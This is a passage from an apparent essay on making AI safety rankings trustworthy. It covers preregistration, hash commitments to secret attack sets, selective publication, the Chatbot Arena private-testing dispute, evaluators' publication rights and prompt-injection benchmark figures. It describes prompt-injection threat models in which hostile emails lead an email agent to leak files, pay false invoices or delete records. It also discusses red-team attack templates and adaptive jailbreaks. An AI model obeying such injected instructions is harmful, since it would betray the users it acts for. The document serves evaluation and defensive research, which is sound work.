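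Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the teams had been free to present that as their main result, between 12 and 14 of the 25 could have claimed a success, which is close to the share of successes among the earlier trials. Kaplan and Irvin also found that the use of placebos hardly changed (60% of trials before 2000 and 64% after), so tougher comparison treatments do not explain the drop.

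Their own list of trials gives two reasons for caution. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as weight, blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials measured deaths, heart attacks or other clinical events, which are harder to prevent. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their teams could not have registered at the planning stage. Registering midway could still have stopped a team from choosing its outcome after seeing the results, but it could not have influenced the trial's original design.

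*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, by Decker and Ottaviani, provides a better-controlled test, using p-values from drug trials reported to ClinicalTrials.gov. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. If nobody adjusts analyses or withholds results to get under that threshold, about as many results should fall just below it as just above. Decker and Ottaviani found a jump at the threshold in trials without preregistration, but not in preregistered trials. The difference held when they compared trials by the same sponsor, so it does not simply reflect honest companies being more likely to preregister.

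Their method detects manipulation of results near the significance threshold, but it would miss a design that favors one side. A company can register a trial that uses too low a dose of a competitor's drug, follow the plan exactly, and get the result it wants. An evaluator can do the same with a set of attacks that favors one model. A registered plan at least lets a critic point out the bias before the result is known.

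### Late entries, vague plans and switched outcomes

A trial can be registered too late to constrain the researchers. Kaplan and Irvin note that research teams entered many of the older trials they reviewed in ClinicalTrials.gov only after publishing the results. Readers should therefore check when a trial was registered, not just whether it was.

A plan registered before testing can still be too vague to check. Suppose an evaluator registers this plan: "We will compare leading models' resistance to prompt injection by attack success rate." It doesn't specify whether reasoning is on, whether filters are on, whether the attacker gets 1, 10 or 100 attempts, which of two judges marks the answers, or which of three ways of weighting the attacks produces the score. These choices alone allow 72 different tests, and the evaluator could run them all and publish any one without breaking the plan.

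Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much such freedom can affect results. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro crossed nine models with different system prompts, questions, starting numbers and rules for outliers, producing 2,430 combinations, any of which a researcher could have defended. Some combinations showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some showed none, and others showed the reverse.

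The remaining failure is that nobody compares the plan with the report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. For each trial, they took the planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, from the last register entry before that date, and then searched the report for every outcome. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

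The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, that were not in the plans and that the authors did not declare as new. Goldacre and colleagues counted any declared change as correct reporting, because there are often good reasons to change an outcome. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that needed correction.

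The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, although all five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting standard that the trials had breached. Ten years after the editors' rule, the plans were public and the discrepancies were easy to document, but the journals' readers mostly did not hear about them.

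A discrepancy does not prove bias, and the COMPare team did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better. They do cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of that question. In half the trials, the switch favoured a significant result.

An evaluator can save critics most of the work of comparing the final report with the registered plan by printing the two side by side, item by item, and marking every departure.

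### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration, mostly on a small scale. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, according to *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023). Reviewers there judged experimental plans before any results existed. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and Vaccaro was still urging them to adopt it in 2026.

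Some teams keep their own records instead. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) compared three leading models under a plan locked before data collection, with software that rejects silent edits. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a catalogue of every idea the team tried, including those it abandoned. Entries can be added but not removed. The catalogue is closer to a study register because it would reveal a test that never led to a paper. But a team can usually rewrite the history of a repository it controls, so a deposit with an outside register is better evidence of the date.

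*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is the closest thing to a preregistered safety ranking. Gringras, a physician, tested whether six models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors, and publicly registered the plan on the Open Science Framework. The main run produced 3,600 responses, but many of the headline results rest on 785 detailed scores, 540 of which came from a pilot that the registered plan excluded. Gringras no longer has most of the individual records for the other 245, so outsiders cannot recompute some of the results.

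Gringras discloses all this, and readers can check the disclosure against the public plan. A third of GPT-5.2's answers to doctors came back empty. If these count as complete failures to help, GPT-5.2 appears to withhold more from doctors than from patients, the opposite of the other models, but it shows the same pattern as the others if the empty answers are left out. Because the plan required leaving them out, readers have less reason to suspect that Gringras chose the exclusion to suit the result.

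The results did not support the registered hypothesis about ranking, that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors. With only five usable models, the test had little chance of detecting such a pattern. Without registration, it would have been easy to drop this hypothesis from the paper.

An AI researcher can run a whole study in secret, register the version that worked and run it again, which is a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the plan together with a rule for choosing a future model, then running the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model did not exist when the plan was registered, nobody can have tuned the study on it.

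Thomas and colleagues tried this on tasks with known answers. In one, models had to classify peer reviews from 2020 as written by AI or by humans. All were presumed human-written because public language models came later. The researchers looked for set-ups that produced a false finding on one model, then checked whether the same set-up did so on the next release. About 73% of the time it did not. They then registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. Of seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible release. With only seven set-ups, the 95% interval for the share that failed runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. The method makes tuning less useful, but more than a quarter of the false findings in the larger set still carried over.

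### A plan for comparing two models

The plan below is for an invented comparison of two invented models, Alder 3 and Birch 2. It takes items from the templates by Vaccaro and by Thomas and colleagues, and adds others that a safety ranking needs, such as the source of the attacks. The evaluator deposits it on 11 January 2027, before anyone attacks either model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | One of the two models obeys hostile emails on fewer office tasks than the other. The evaluator will name a safer model only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, and will otherwise report a tie. |
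| Threat | A skilled outsider who can send a user's email agent up to 16 messages and wants it to leak a file, pay a false invoice or delete records |
| Models and dates | Alder 3 (alder-3-2026-12-08) and Birch 2 (birch-2-2026-11-20), each developer's most capable model on general sale on 4 January 2027; final test from 8 to 12 February |
| Settings | As customers get it: ordinary paid API accounts, default reasoning and filters; the same agent software and system prompt for both |
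| Attack sources | Eight testers each spend ten hours on each model, in random order, using 50 practice tasks. For each model, each tester submits the template that worked on the most practice tasks. This gives 16 templates, eight from each model. |
| Attempt budget | Each template once on each of 300 new tasks: 16 attempts per task, 4,800 per model |
| Judge and rubric | A program checks whether the agent completed the harmful action; starting it without finishing does not count. Two people who do not know which model they are reading check 100 recorded successes per model (or all, if fewer) and 100 recorded failures. |
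| Main measure | Share of the 300 tasks on which at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds |
| Other measures | Success rate per attempt; separate results for the templates found on each model |
| Exclusions | After a service error, repeat the attempt once. After a second error, drop that attempt for both models. A refusal or a block by a filter counts as a failed attack. No ranking if more than 5% of attempts drop out. |
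| Stopping rule | Stop after all 9,600 attempts. Nobody calculates a score before then. |
| Pilot work | Three system prompts and two judging programs, tried on 20 other tasks with two older models; all results attached |
| Funders | $150,000 from a foundation; $4,000 in free credits from Alder's developer and none from Birch's |
| Publication date | 15 March 2027, whichever model wins |

Writing the plan forces the evaluator to work out whether the test is large enough. With 300 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 8 percentage points if the results on the two models are unrelated, and smaller if both tend to fail on the same tasks. This figure doesn't account for which eight testers happened to take part, so the true margin is wider. An evaluator who expects a difference of 5 points should add tasks and testers before testing begins, because adding them after seeing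 a disappointing result would be another way of choosing the winner.

The stopping rule guards against a similar mistake. Suppose two models are equally safe, and an evaluator tests them in five equal batches, checks the scores after each and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The evaluator will announce a false winner about 14% of the time.

The entry on pilot work comes from Vaccaro, who asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering their final choice. Trying several is legitimate, but if the evaluator had tried 15 system prompts on Alder and Birch, the same models being compared, the chosen prompt might be the one that happened to show a difference between them.

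### Secret attacks

An evaluator can keep its attacks secret and still prove later that it did not change them, by publishing a cryptographic hash of them before testing. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which is always 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing a comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its SHA-256 hash, or to build a second file with the same hash.

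For the Alder and Birch test, the procedure would be:

1. When the testers have finished, the evaluator puts the 16 templates and the 300 tasks in one file and adds a long random string.
2. It computes the file's hash and adds that to the public register before the final test.
3. After the test, it gives the file to an auditor, or publishes it once the attacks can no longer do harm.
4. The auditor computes the hash again. If it matches, the file is the one that existed on the date of the deposit.

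The random string prevents guessing. Without it, a developer who suspected the file was a particular known collection of attacks could hash that collection and see whether the result matched.

If the full set is too sensitive even for an auditor, the evaluator can hash each attack with its own random string and deposit the list of hashes. After the test, the auditor picks some attacks at random and asks to see only those. If the evaluator had swapped 5% of a large set, a sample of 100 would include at least one swapped attack more than 99% of the time.

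A matching hash proves that the file did not change, but not that the attacks were fair or that the evaluator used them as planned, so the auditor also needs the test logs. An evaluator could also deposit hashes of ten attack sets and open only the one that gave the result it wanted. To prevent this, the register should list every hash the evaluator deposits, and the evaluator should have to open or explain each one.

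Cryptography is changing quickly. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the US National Security Agency told organisations to make an inventory of their public-key algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Hash functions are not public-key algorithms, but an evaluator who must keep attacks secret for years can, with little effort, protect itself against a weakness in one by depositing hashes from two unrelated functions and leaving a sealed copy with a third party.

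### Adaptive attackers

The safety test in *Thomson* (2026) gives every model the same 11,167 cases, fixed beforehand. It excludes jailbreaks that adapt to the target's responses, because nobody can write all their prompts in advance. This keeps the comparison uniform but omits the kind of attack that worked best in CAISI's experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The evaluator can instead register the procedure. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) similarly suggests that researchers who tune their models as they go could register the tuning method instead of the final settings. For human attackers, the plan can fix how the evaluator recruits and pays them, how many hours they spend on each model and what they can see. For an automated attacker, it can fix the software version, the model that writes the attacks, the number of turns and the computing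 budget. The evaluator then keeps a complete log so that an auditor can check whether both models faced the planned effort.

The Alder and Birch plan uses both methods, registering the testers' hours before they start and fixing their templates with a hash before the final test. An auditor who found that the testers had spent 80 hours on Alder and 50 on Birch would know that the evaluator had broken the plan, even without understanding the attacks.

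### Cheap tests and forewarned developers

Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can try many versions and readers will see only one. Both have a point, since a researcher can also easily try many versions of a cheap test and pick one before registering. The date on a plan proves that the plan existed by then, but someone may already have run the test.

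Disclosing pilot work helps if the evaluator is honest. For readers who doubt the evaluator's honesty, the approach of Thomas and colleagues is stronger. A safety evaluator could use current models to choose its judge, rubric and settings, then register them for each developer's next release. This does not help a hospital that has to choose between models already on sale. To compare those models, the evaluator could deposit a hash of 3,000 possible tasks and let a public lottery draw, held after registration, decide which 300 to use. The evaluator could then no longer pick which of those tasks to use, though it could still have tuned the settings.

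A public plan also warns developers. Alder's developer could read in January that someone will test email agents in February, and tighten its filters for a few weeks. The evaluator can avoid this by depositing only a hash of the plan and publishing the plan itself when testing ends. The register must then show that a sealed plan exists and when it is due to be published, or the evaluator could withhold the plans whose results it disliked.

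### Unplanned findings and new models

Preregistration still allows unplanned analyses. Suppose the evaluator notices afterwards that Alder fails mainly when the hostile text is in a calendar invitation. That may be the most useful finding in the test, and the report should include it, labelled as exploratory. But an evaluator who compares two equally safe models on 20 separate kinds of task has about a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that looks significant at the 5% level. The next round can test whether the calendar finding holds on new tasks.

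Evaluators can plan some changes. Vaccaro recommends writing decision rules in advance for studies that proceed in stages. For example, the evaluator might state that if the testers break neither model on more than one practice task, they will all get ten more hours on both.

The registration should include a rule for new releases, because a developer may replace or withdraw a model before testing is complete. One workable rule for the example has three parts. If Birch 3 replaces Birch 2 before testing starts, the testers attack Birch 3 instead. If Birch 3 is released after testing starts, the evaluator finishes the registered comparison with Birch 2. If the developer withdraws Birch 2 before the test is complete, the evaluator publishes the partial results, marked as incomplete, and names no winner.

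Adding Birch 3 to the finished table by running the same 16 templates on it would give it an advantage over Alder 3, because eight of those templates were found on Alder 3 and none on Birch 3. To add it fairly, the testers would need to find eight templates on Birch 3 with the same hours of work, then run them all on Alder 3 too.

Every other change should go into the register as a dated amendment, with the reason and a note on whether anyone had seen scores from the final test. Changing the judging program on 5 February because it crashes is routine. The same change on 13 February, after the evaluator has seen that Birch is ahead, may be just as justified, but the report should give the results under both programs.

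## Deciding which results are published

An evaluator can register a comparison, carry it out as planned, and then publish nothing because the model it favored lost. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish the score of only one. There is little direct evidence of how often either happens in safety rankings. The best-documented case comes from a leaderboard that does not measure safety.

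Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and is separate from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, has users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The rating measures what users prefer and does not measure safety, so a model that helps with a dangerous request may well win the vote for doing so. However, the way developers obtained high rankings on Chatbot Arena could work just as well in a safety ranking.

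### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used about two million votes and the leaderboard's history from January 2024 to April 2025 to audit 243 models from 42 developers. To find tests that the leaderboard did not show, they also collected 5,800 matches from the site in early 2025, some of which included models with code names. The team asked each of these models who had made it, and assigned it to a developer if it consistently gave the same answer.

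By this count, Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The team found no private variants from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. The counts are also probably too low for developers that launched models at other times of year.

A developer saw each private variant's score and could withdraw that score, while the public saw only the model the developer released. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the developer with 27 variants then released one model, which ranked second.

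Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained and ran a small experiment instead. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Private tests also give a developer data, because it can keep the questions users ask its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To test whether such data help, they trained the same base model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Chatbot Arena data. On 500 held-out questions from the site, its win rate against one of Meta's models rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its scores on a general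 knowledge test were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The data improved performance on the kind of question the leaderboard uses, but apparently not on anything else. If one developer receives the attacks from a safety contest, its models may likewise improve only against that kind of attack.

The operators had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Users' questions change over time, so a retired model's rating reflects old questions. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the order of all four.

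Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and started the investigation after noticing that users seldom saw one of them. Singh and colleagues disclose this connection, which gives them a reason to look for unfair treatment. It does little to make their count of variants less reliable, because they published the code names for others to check.

### The arithmetic of choosing the best

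Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model against hostile emails. Each variant has a true attack success rate of 10% and faces 225 independent attacks, so its measured score has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The lowest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard errors below the mean. The best score will therefore average about 6% (10 − 2 × 2), even though the variants are equally safe.

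| Variants tested | Average best score, 225 attacks on each | Average best score, 22,500 attacks on each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| 27 | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 9.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a developer limited to ten could still benefit considerably from luck. Using a larger test reduces the effect of luck much more than limiting the number of variants. If a competitor has a safer model, with a true rate of 8%, and runs the same 225-attack test on it once, the developer with 27 variants will still publish the better score about four times in five.

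The calculation assumes that chance affects each variant's score independently. If all 27 face the same attacks and respond in much the same way, their errors will be correlated and the gain from choosing among them will be smaller.

Variants of a real model also differ in their true rates. Suppose these rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test is as noisy as before. The best of the 27 will then score about 4.3% on average, while its true rate will average about 7.2%. The developer has found a safer model and is right to release it, but the published score makes it look about 3 points safer than it is. If the developer tests the chosen variant again on new attacks and publishes only the second score, it can still release the safer model without exaggerating its safety.

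### The operators' reply and the new rules

Arena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the study and correctly pointed out that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site at the time, described anonymous tests whose results went privately to the developer, who could withdraw the model. But the operators' reply also promised that a future policy would state explicitly that developers may test several variants, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later did. A small lab that read the rules in 2024 would have known that private tests existed, but perhaps not that it could run 27 of them.

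They also disagreed about how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues' summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but their fuller account of the simulation gives about 50 points from 20. The operators estimate about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, their technical note, objects that the original simulation's result depended on how much the researchers assumed variants would differ, and that it mixed real differences with luck.

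The objection is sound, and the operators' own figure of 11 points is plausible for a heavily tested model. The best of 50 equal variants would gain that much by luck if each rating had a standard error of about 5 points. But the two identical copies had standard errors of about 11 points. With errors that large, the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 22 points by luck, more than the gap that put four models between the copies. The operators replied that the copies' confidence intervals overlap, so their scores do not really differ. This is also true, and it is the reason a developer should not be able to submit many copies and keep the highest score.

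The operators' best argument is that Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes. If luck inflates a model's score in 3,000 private votes, adding 3,000 new votes halves the inflation, and adding 27,000 cuts it by nine-tenths. Most safety benchmarks have no such correction, because the evaluator runs a fixed set of attacks once and the lucky score stays in the table.

The operators also argue that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This defence works only if people get the model that was ranked. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added a separate entry for the version that Meta had released for download.

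Two of the disputes matter less. The operators objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and said the correct share was 40.9%. In the published study, the shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains. The operators also noted that an AI judge, not the site's users, had scored the training experiment. The experiment therefore shows that the data can help on similar questions, but not how many places a developer would gain in the ranking.

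The rules have since become stricter. Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats a score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A developer whose score is published at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will sell, and Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ. Arena lists retired models publicly and does not let anyone stop the test of a public model once it has begun. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also said that developers could choose a system prompt for public models, but the later version omits that sentence.

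Singh and colleagues' main recommendation was to publish every private score permanently, and the operators have not adopted it. Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and does not require anyone to publish how many were tested. Pre-release testing is a large part of what the site does. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and some 400 public models. Arena argues that companies would otherwise choose between variants behind closed doors, and that testing on the site gives users a voice. Users vote on the variants but never learn how the losing ones did.

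### What developers put in system cards

A developer writing a system card can decide, without needing a leaderboard's permission, which tests to run, which to report, and whether to include other developers' models.

Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally safe competitor on ten separate tests, each with a standard error of 2 points per model, and reports only the three results most favourable to its model. Although every reported number is accurate, those three results will show an average lead of about 3 points, and all three will favour its model about 95% of the time.

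The three largest American developers report prompt injection results that are not directly comparable. Anthropic's browser results for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's connector score for GPT-5.5, as noted earlier, come from different kinds of attack. Anthropic also reported a contest that included competitors' models. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) described automated attacks that adapt to the model and try to make an agent send out a user's private information. It compared versions of Gemini with one another. Readers can use each document to see whether that developer is improving, but they cannot use the documents to rank the three developers.

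These documents also contain results that a purely self-interested author would have left out. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on the connector test, and Anthropic disclosed that thinking made three of its four models easier to hijack in a browser. Readers still can't tell from these disclosures what else the companies measured.

The simplest safeguard is for a developer to report the same tests for each new model as it did for the last one, or explain why it dropped any. Readers can check this by comparing the two model cards. Dropping a test because every model now passes it is reasonable, but the developer should then publish the final scores. The developer should also state how many candidate versions it ran on each reported test and whether the published score comes from the run it used to choose between them.

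### Evaluators' rights to publish

An outside evaluator with no model to sell may still need a developer's consent to publish. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can remove. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, including on whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish.

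Three weeks later, METR published its first report under this kind of access, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, declined to provide the missing material, but accepted in a letter that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

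A developer without a veto can still remove most of the evidence, even if each redaction fits a narrow category. The right to disclose the redactions is valuable here because it let METR publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that table, readers would not have known how much was missing.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own terms in detail. Transluce controls the text of its report and takes no payment. It may state whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results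 on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

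None of these assessments is a ranking, but their different terms could distort a ranking built from them. Suppose METR and Transluce find equally serious faults at two companies, one in a model sold to the public and the other in a model used only internally. The first fault would appear in a public report and the second only in a report to the board committee. A reader comparing the public reports would think the second company was safer.

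Developers' terms of use are an obstacle for evaluators without any agreement. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that these terms forbid much of what safety researchers need to do, such as getting around a model's safeguards, and that researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. They propose that developers promise not to punish good-faith research. Until developers do, a model may be missing from a table because its developer's terms deterred the evaluator, and the table should include a note about this.

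### When delay is justified

Some results would help attackers if published immediately. If an evaluator finds that hidden text in calendar invitations hijacks a popular agent 40% of the time, publishing that finding, even without further details, shows criminals where to look. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and AI evaluators can do the same.

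The delay should cover as little information as possible. The evaluator can usually publish a model's overall score immediately and withhold only the attack texts and the breakdown by type of attack. If even the score would reveal too much, the model's row in the table can read "result withheld until 13 May". Omitting the row would benefit the developer, because readers would see its competitors' failures on launch day and might never return to see its own.

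The earlier rule for pre-release tests should also apply to these delays, so that every developer gets equal time for repairs and the original score stays in the table. Without this rule, a developer could ask for a delay to replace a bad result. The repair time should start when each developer receives a usable report.

### Antidepressant trials that nobody published

Medicine offers a rare chance to count unpublished results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) uses the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

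The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues considered misleadingly positive, and only three appeared as the agency had seen them. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have found 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94%, when the true share was 51%. The drugs' measured benefit was also about a third larger in the journals than in the agency's files. (Oostrom's later work suggests that missing trials may explain much of the sponsorship effect as well.)

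The 11 rewritten trials matter for AI rankings too, because a requirement to publish something would not have exposed the rewriting. Turner and colleagues could recognise it only because the agency's files recorded each trial's planned main outcome and its result.

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data, and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers the first 4,209 trials that fell due under the law's detailed rules. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of them on time and for 64% by the time of the study, and the government had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals did, so results can be missing for reasons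 other than commercial interest, such as researchers never finishing the paperwork.

The law allowed fines, but none had been imposed, and over a third of the trial results were still missing. However, DeVito and colleagues could name every overdue trial because each trial was entered in the register before its results were. Nobody can yet make a similar list of unreported AI safety comparisons.

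### A results register

AI evaluators could set up a similar register without waiting for a law. An evaluator would open an entry with each of the public study plans discussed earlier, and would have to close it with a result or an explanation. The register would list every comparison, completed or abandoned. The entries below continue the invented example of Alder 3 and Birch 2.

| Comparison | Status | Result | Withheld |
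|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 3 and Birch 2, hostile emails | Completed 12 February 2027, 9,600 attempts | Attackers succeeded on 24% of tasks against Alder and 20% against Birch; a tie, since the interval for the difference includes zero | Attack texts, until 13 May |
| Alder 3 and Birch 2, hostile web pages | Abandoned 2 March 2027 after 3,100 attempts, when Birch's developer closed the evaluator's account; nobody had calculated a score | Partial results attached; no winner named | Nothing |
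| Alder 3, developer's own test for its system card | Completed 20 November 2026 | Twelve candidates scored from 5% to 13%; the chosen one scored 5%, then 8% on new attacks | Details of the unreleased candidates |

The first entry is a tie, which makes a poor headline and might otherwise go unpublished. The second shows why an evaluator should record who stopped a test and whether anyone had seen the scores, since abandoning a comparison after seeing which model is ahead is a choice about the result, whatever the official reason.

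The third entry raises the hardest question, which is how much developers should have to publish. They test their models constantly during training, and a rule that they publish everything would overwhelm readers and might discourage testing. A workable rule would require an entry only for comparisons that name another company's model and for tests whose results the developer intends to quote in public. For the second kind, the entry should give the number of versions tested and the range of their scores. A developer could still run a secret trial before deciding what to quote, so the rule relies partly on developers' honesty.

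An auditor can check some of this against the evaluator's bills. If the evaluator registered 9,600 attempts but paid for enough use of the two models to make 40,000, it needs to explain the difference. Bills are less useful for checking tests of open-weight models, because evaluators can run those on their own machines.

Evaluators will sometimes have good reasons to withhold detail, and METR's practice, including its table of redactions, is one example of how to do so openly. For an earlier review, METR (2026) had access to the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and assessed the redactions against stated criteria, including their scope and the reasons for them. Sato, a METR researcher, listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 evaluation, such as long extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that the cuts did not change its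 conclusions. A register entry should similarly give the kind of material withheld, the reason, who asked for it to be withheld, whether the conclusion depends on it, and when the evaluator will publish it or reconsider withholding it. The main score, the number of attempts and the identity of the models should always be made public eventually.

Ranked developers need a right of reply, because evaluators make mistakes. The exchange over Chatbot Arena was useful to readers partly because the operators answered point by point in public. The evaluator should send every developer the results for its own model on the same day, give them all the same time to respond, perhaps 14 days, and publish the replies beside the ranking. Developers could correct factual errors, such as the wrong model version, but could not block publication.

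Corrections can also introduce bias if only some developers ask for them. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 attacks on each of two models and records 100 successes for each, 20 of which are the judge's mistakes. One developer has a team that contests the mistakes, and the other does not reply. If the evaluator rechecks only the contested answers, the first model's attack success rate falls to 8% while the second's stays at 10%. When one developer finds a type of error, the evaluator should look for it in every model's results.

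The register would need someone to enforce it. AI conferences, large customers and news organisations could refuse to use a ranking whose evaluator has overdue entries, much as medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. Evaluators who register would at first look worse than those who do not, because only their abandoned tests and ties would be public. Customers and editors would therefore have to trust an evaluator with no register less than one whose register shows abandoned tests and ties.

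## Checking a published ranking

Most readers cannot rerun a safety ranking, but they can check a lot using the documents published with it. The steps below start with those most likely to make the rest unnecessary.

1. Restate the result as a claim about particular model versions and one kind of attack. If the reader is worried about a different kind of attack, the ranking is of little use.
2. Find out who ran the tests on each model, who paid, and which ranked developers they depend on.
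3. Find out where the attacks came from, which ones the evaluator kept, and how many attempts each model faced.
4. Compare the models' settings, especially reasoning and filters.
5. Look for the judge's error rates on each model's answers.
6. Compare the gap with its margin of error, and see whether another reasonable way of scoring changes the order.
7. Look for missing models, missing tests and newer versions.
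8. Look for a second evaluator, with different funders and different attacks, that tested the same versions.

Most rankings will fail at least one of these checks, so the reader also needs to work out which model each problem would favour. A flaw that could only have hurt the leading model does not weaken the case for its lead, but missing information about something that could have helped it matters more, especially if its lead is small.

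### The comparison in the Claude Opus 5 system card

In July 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of its models with competitors' on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. It had built the benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK and US government institutes and other developers. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The figure for Claude Fable 5 below comes from The Decoder.

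| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (best model from another developer) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

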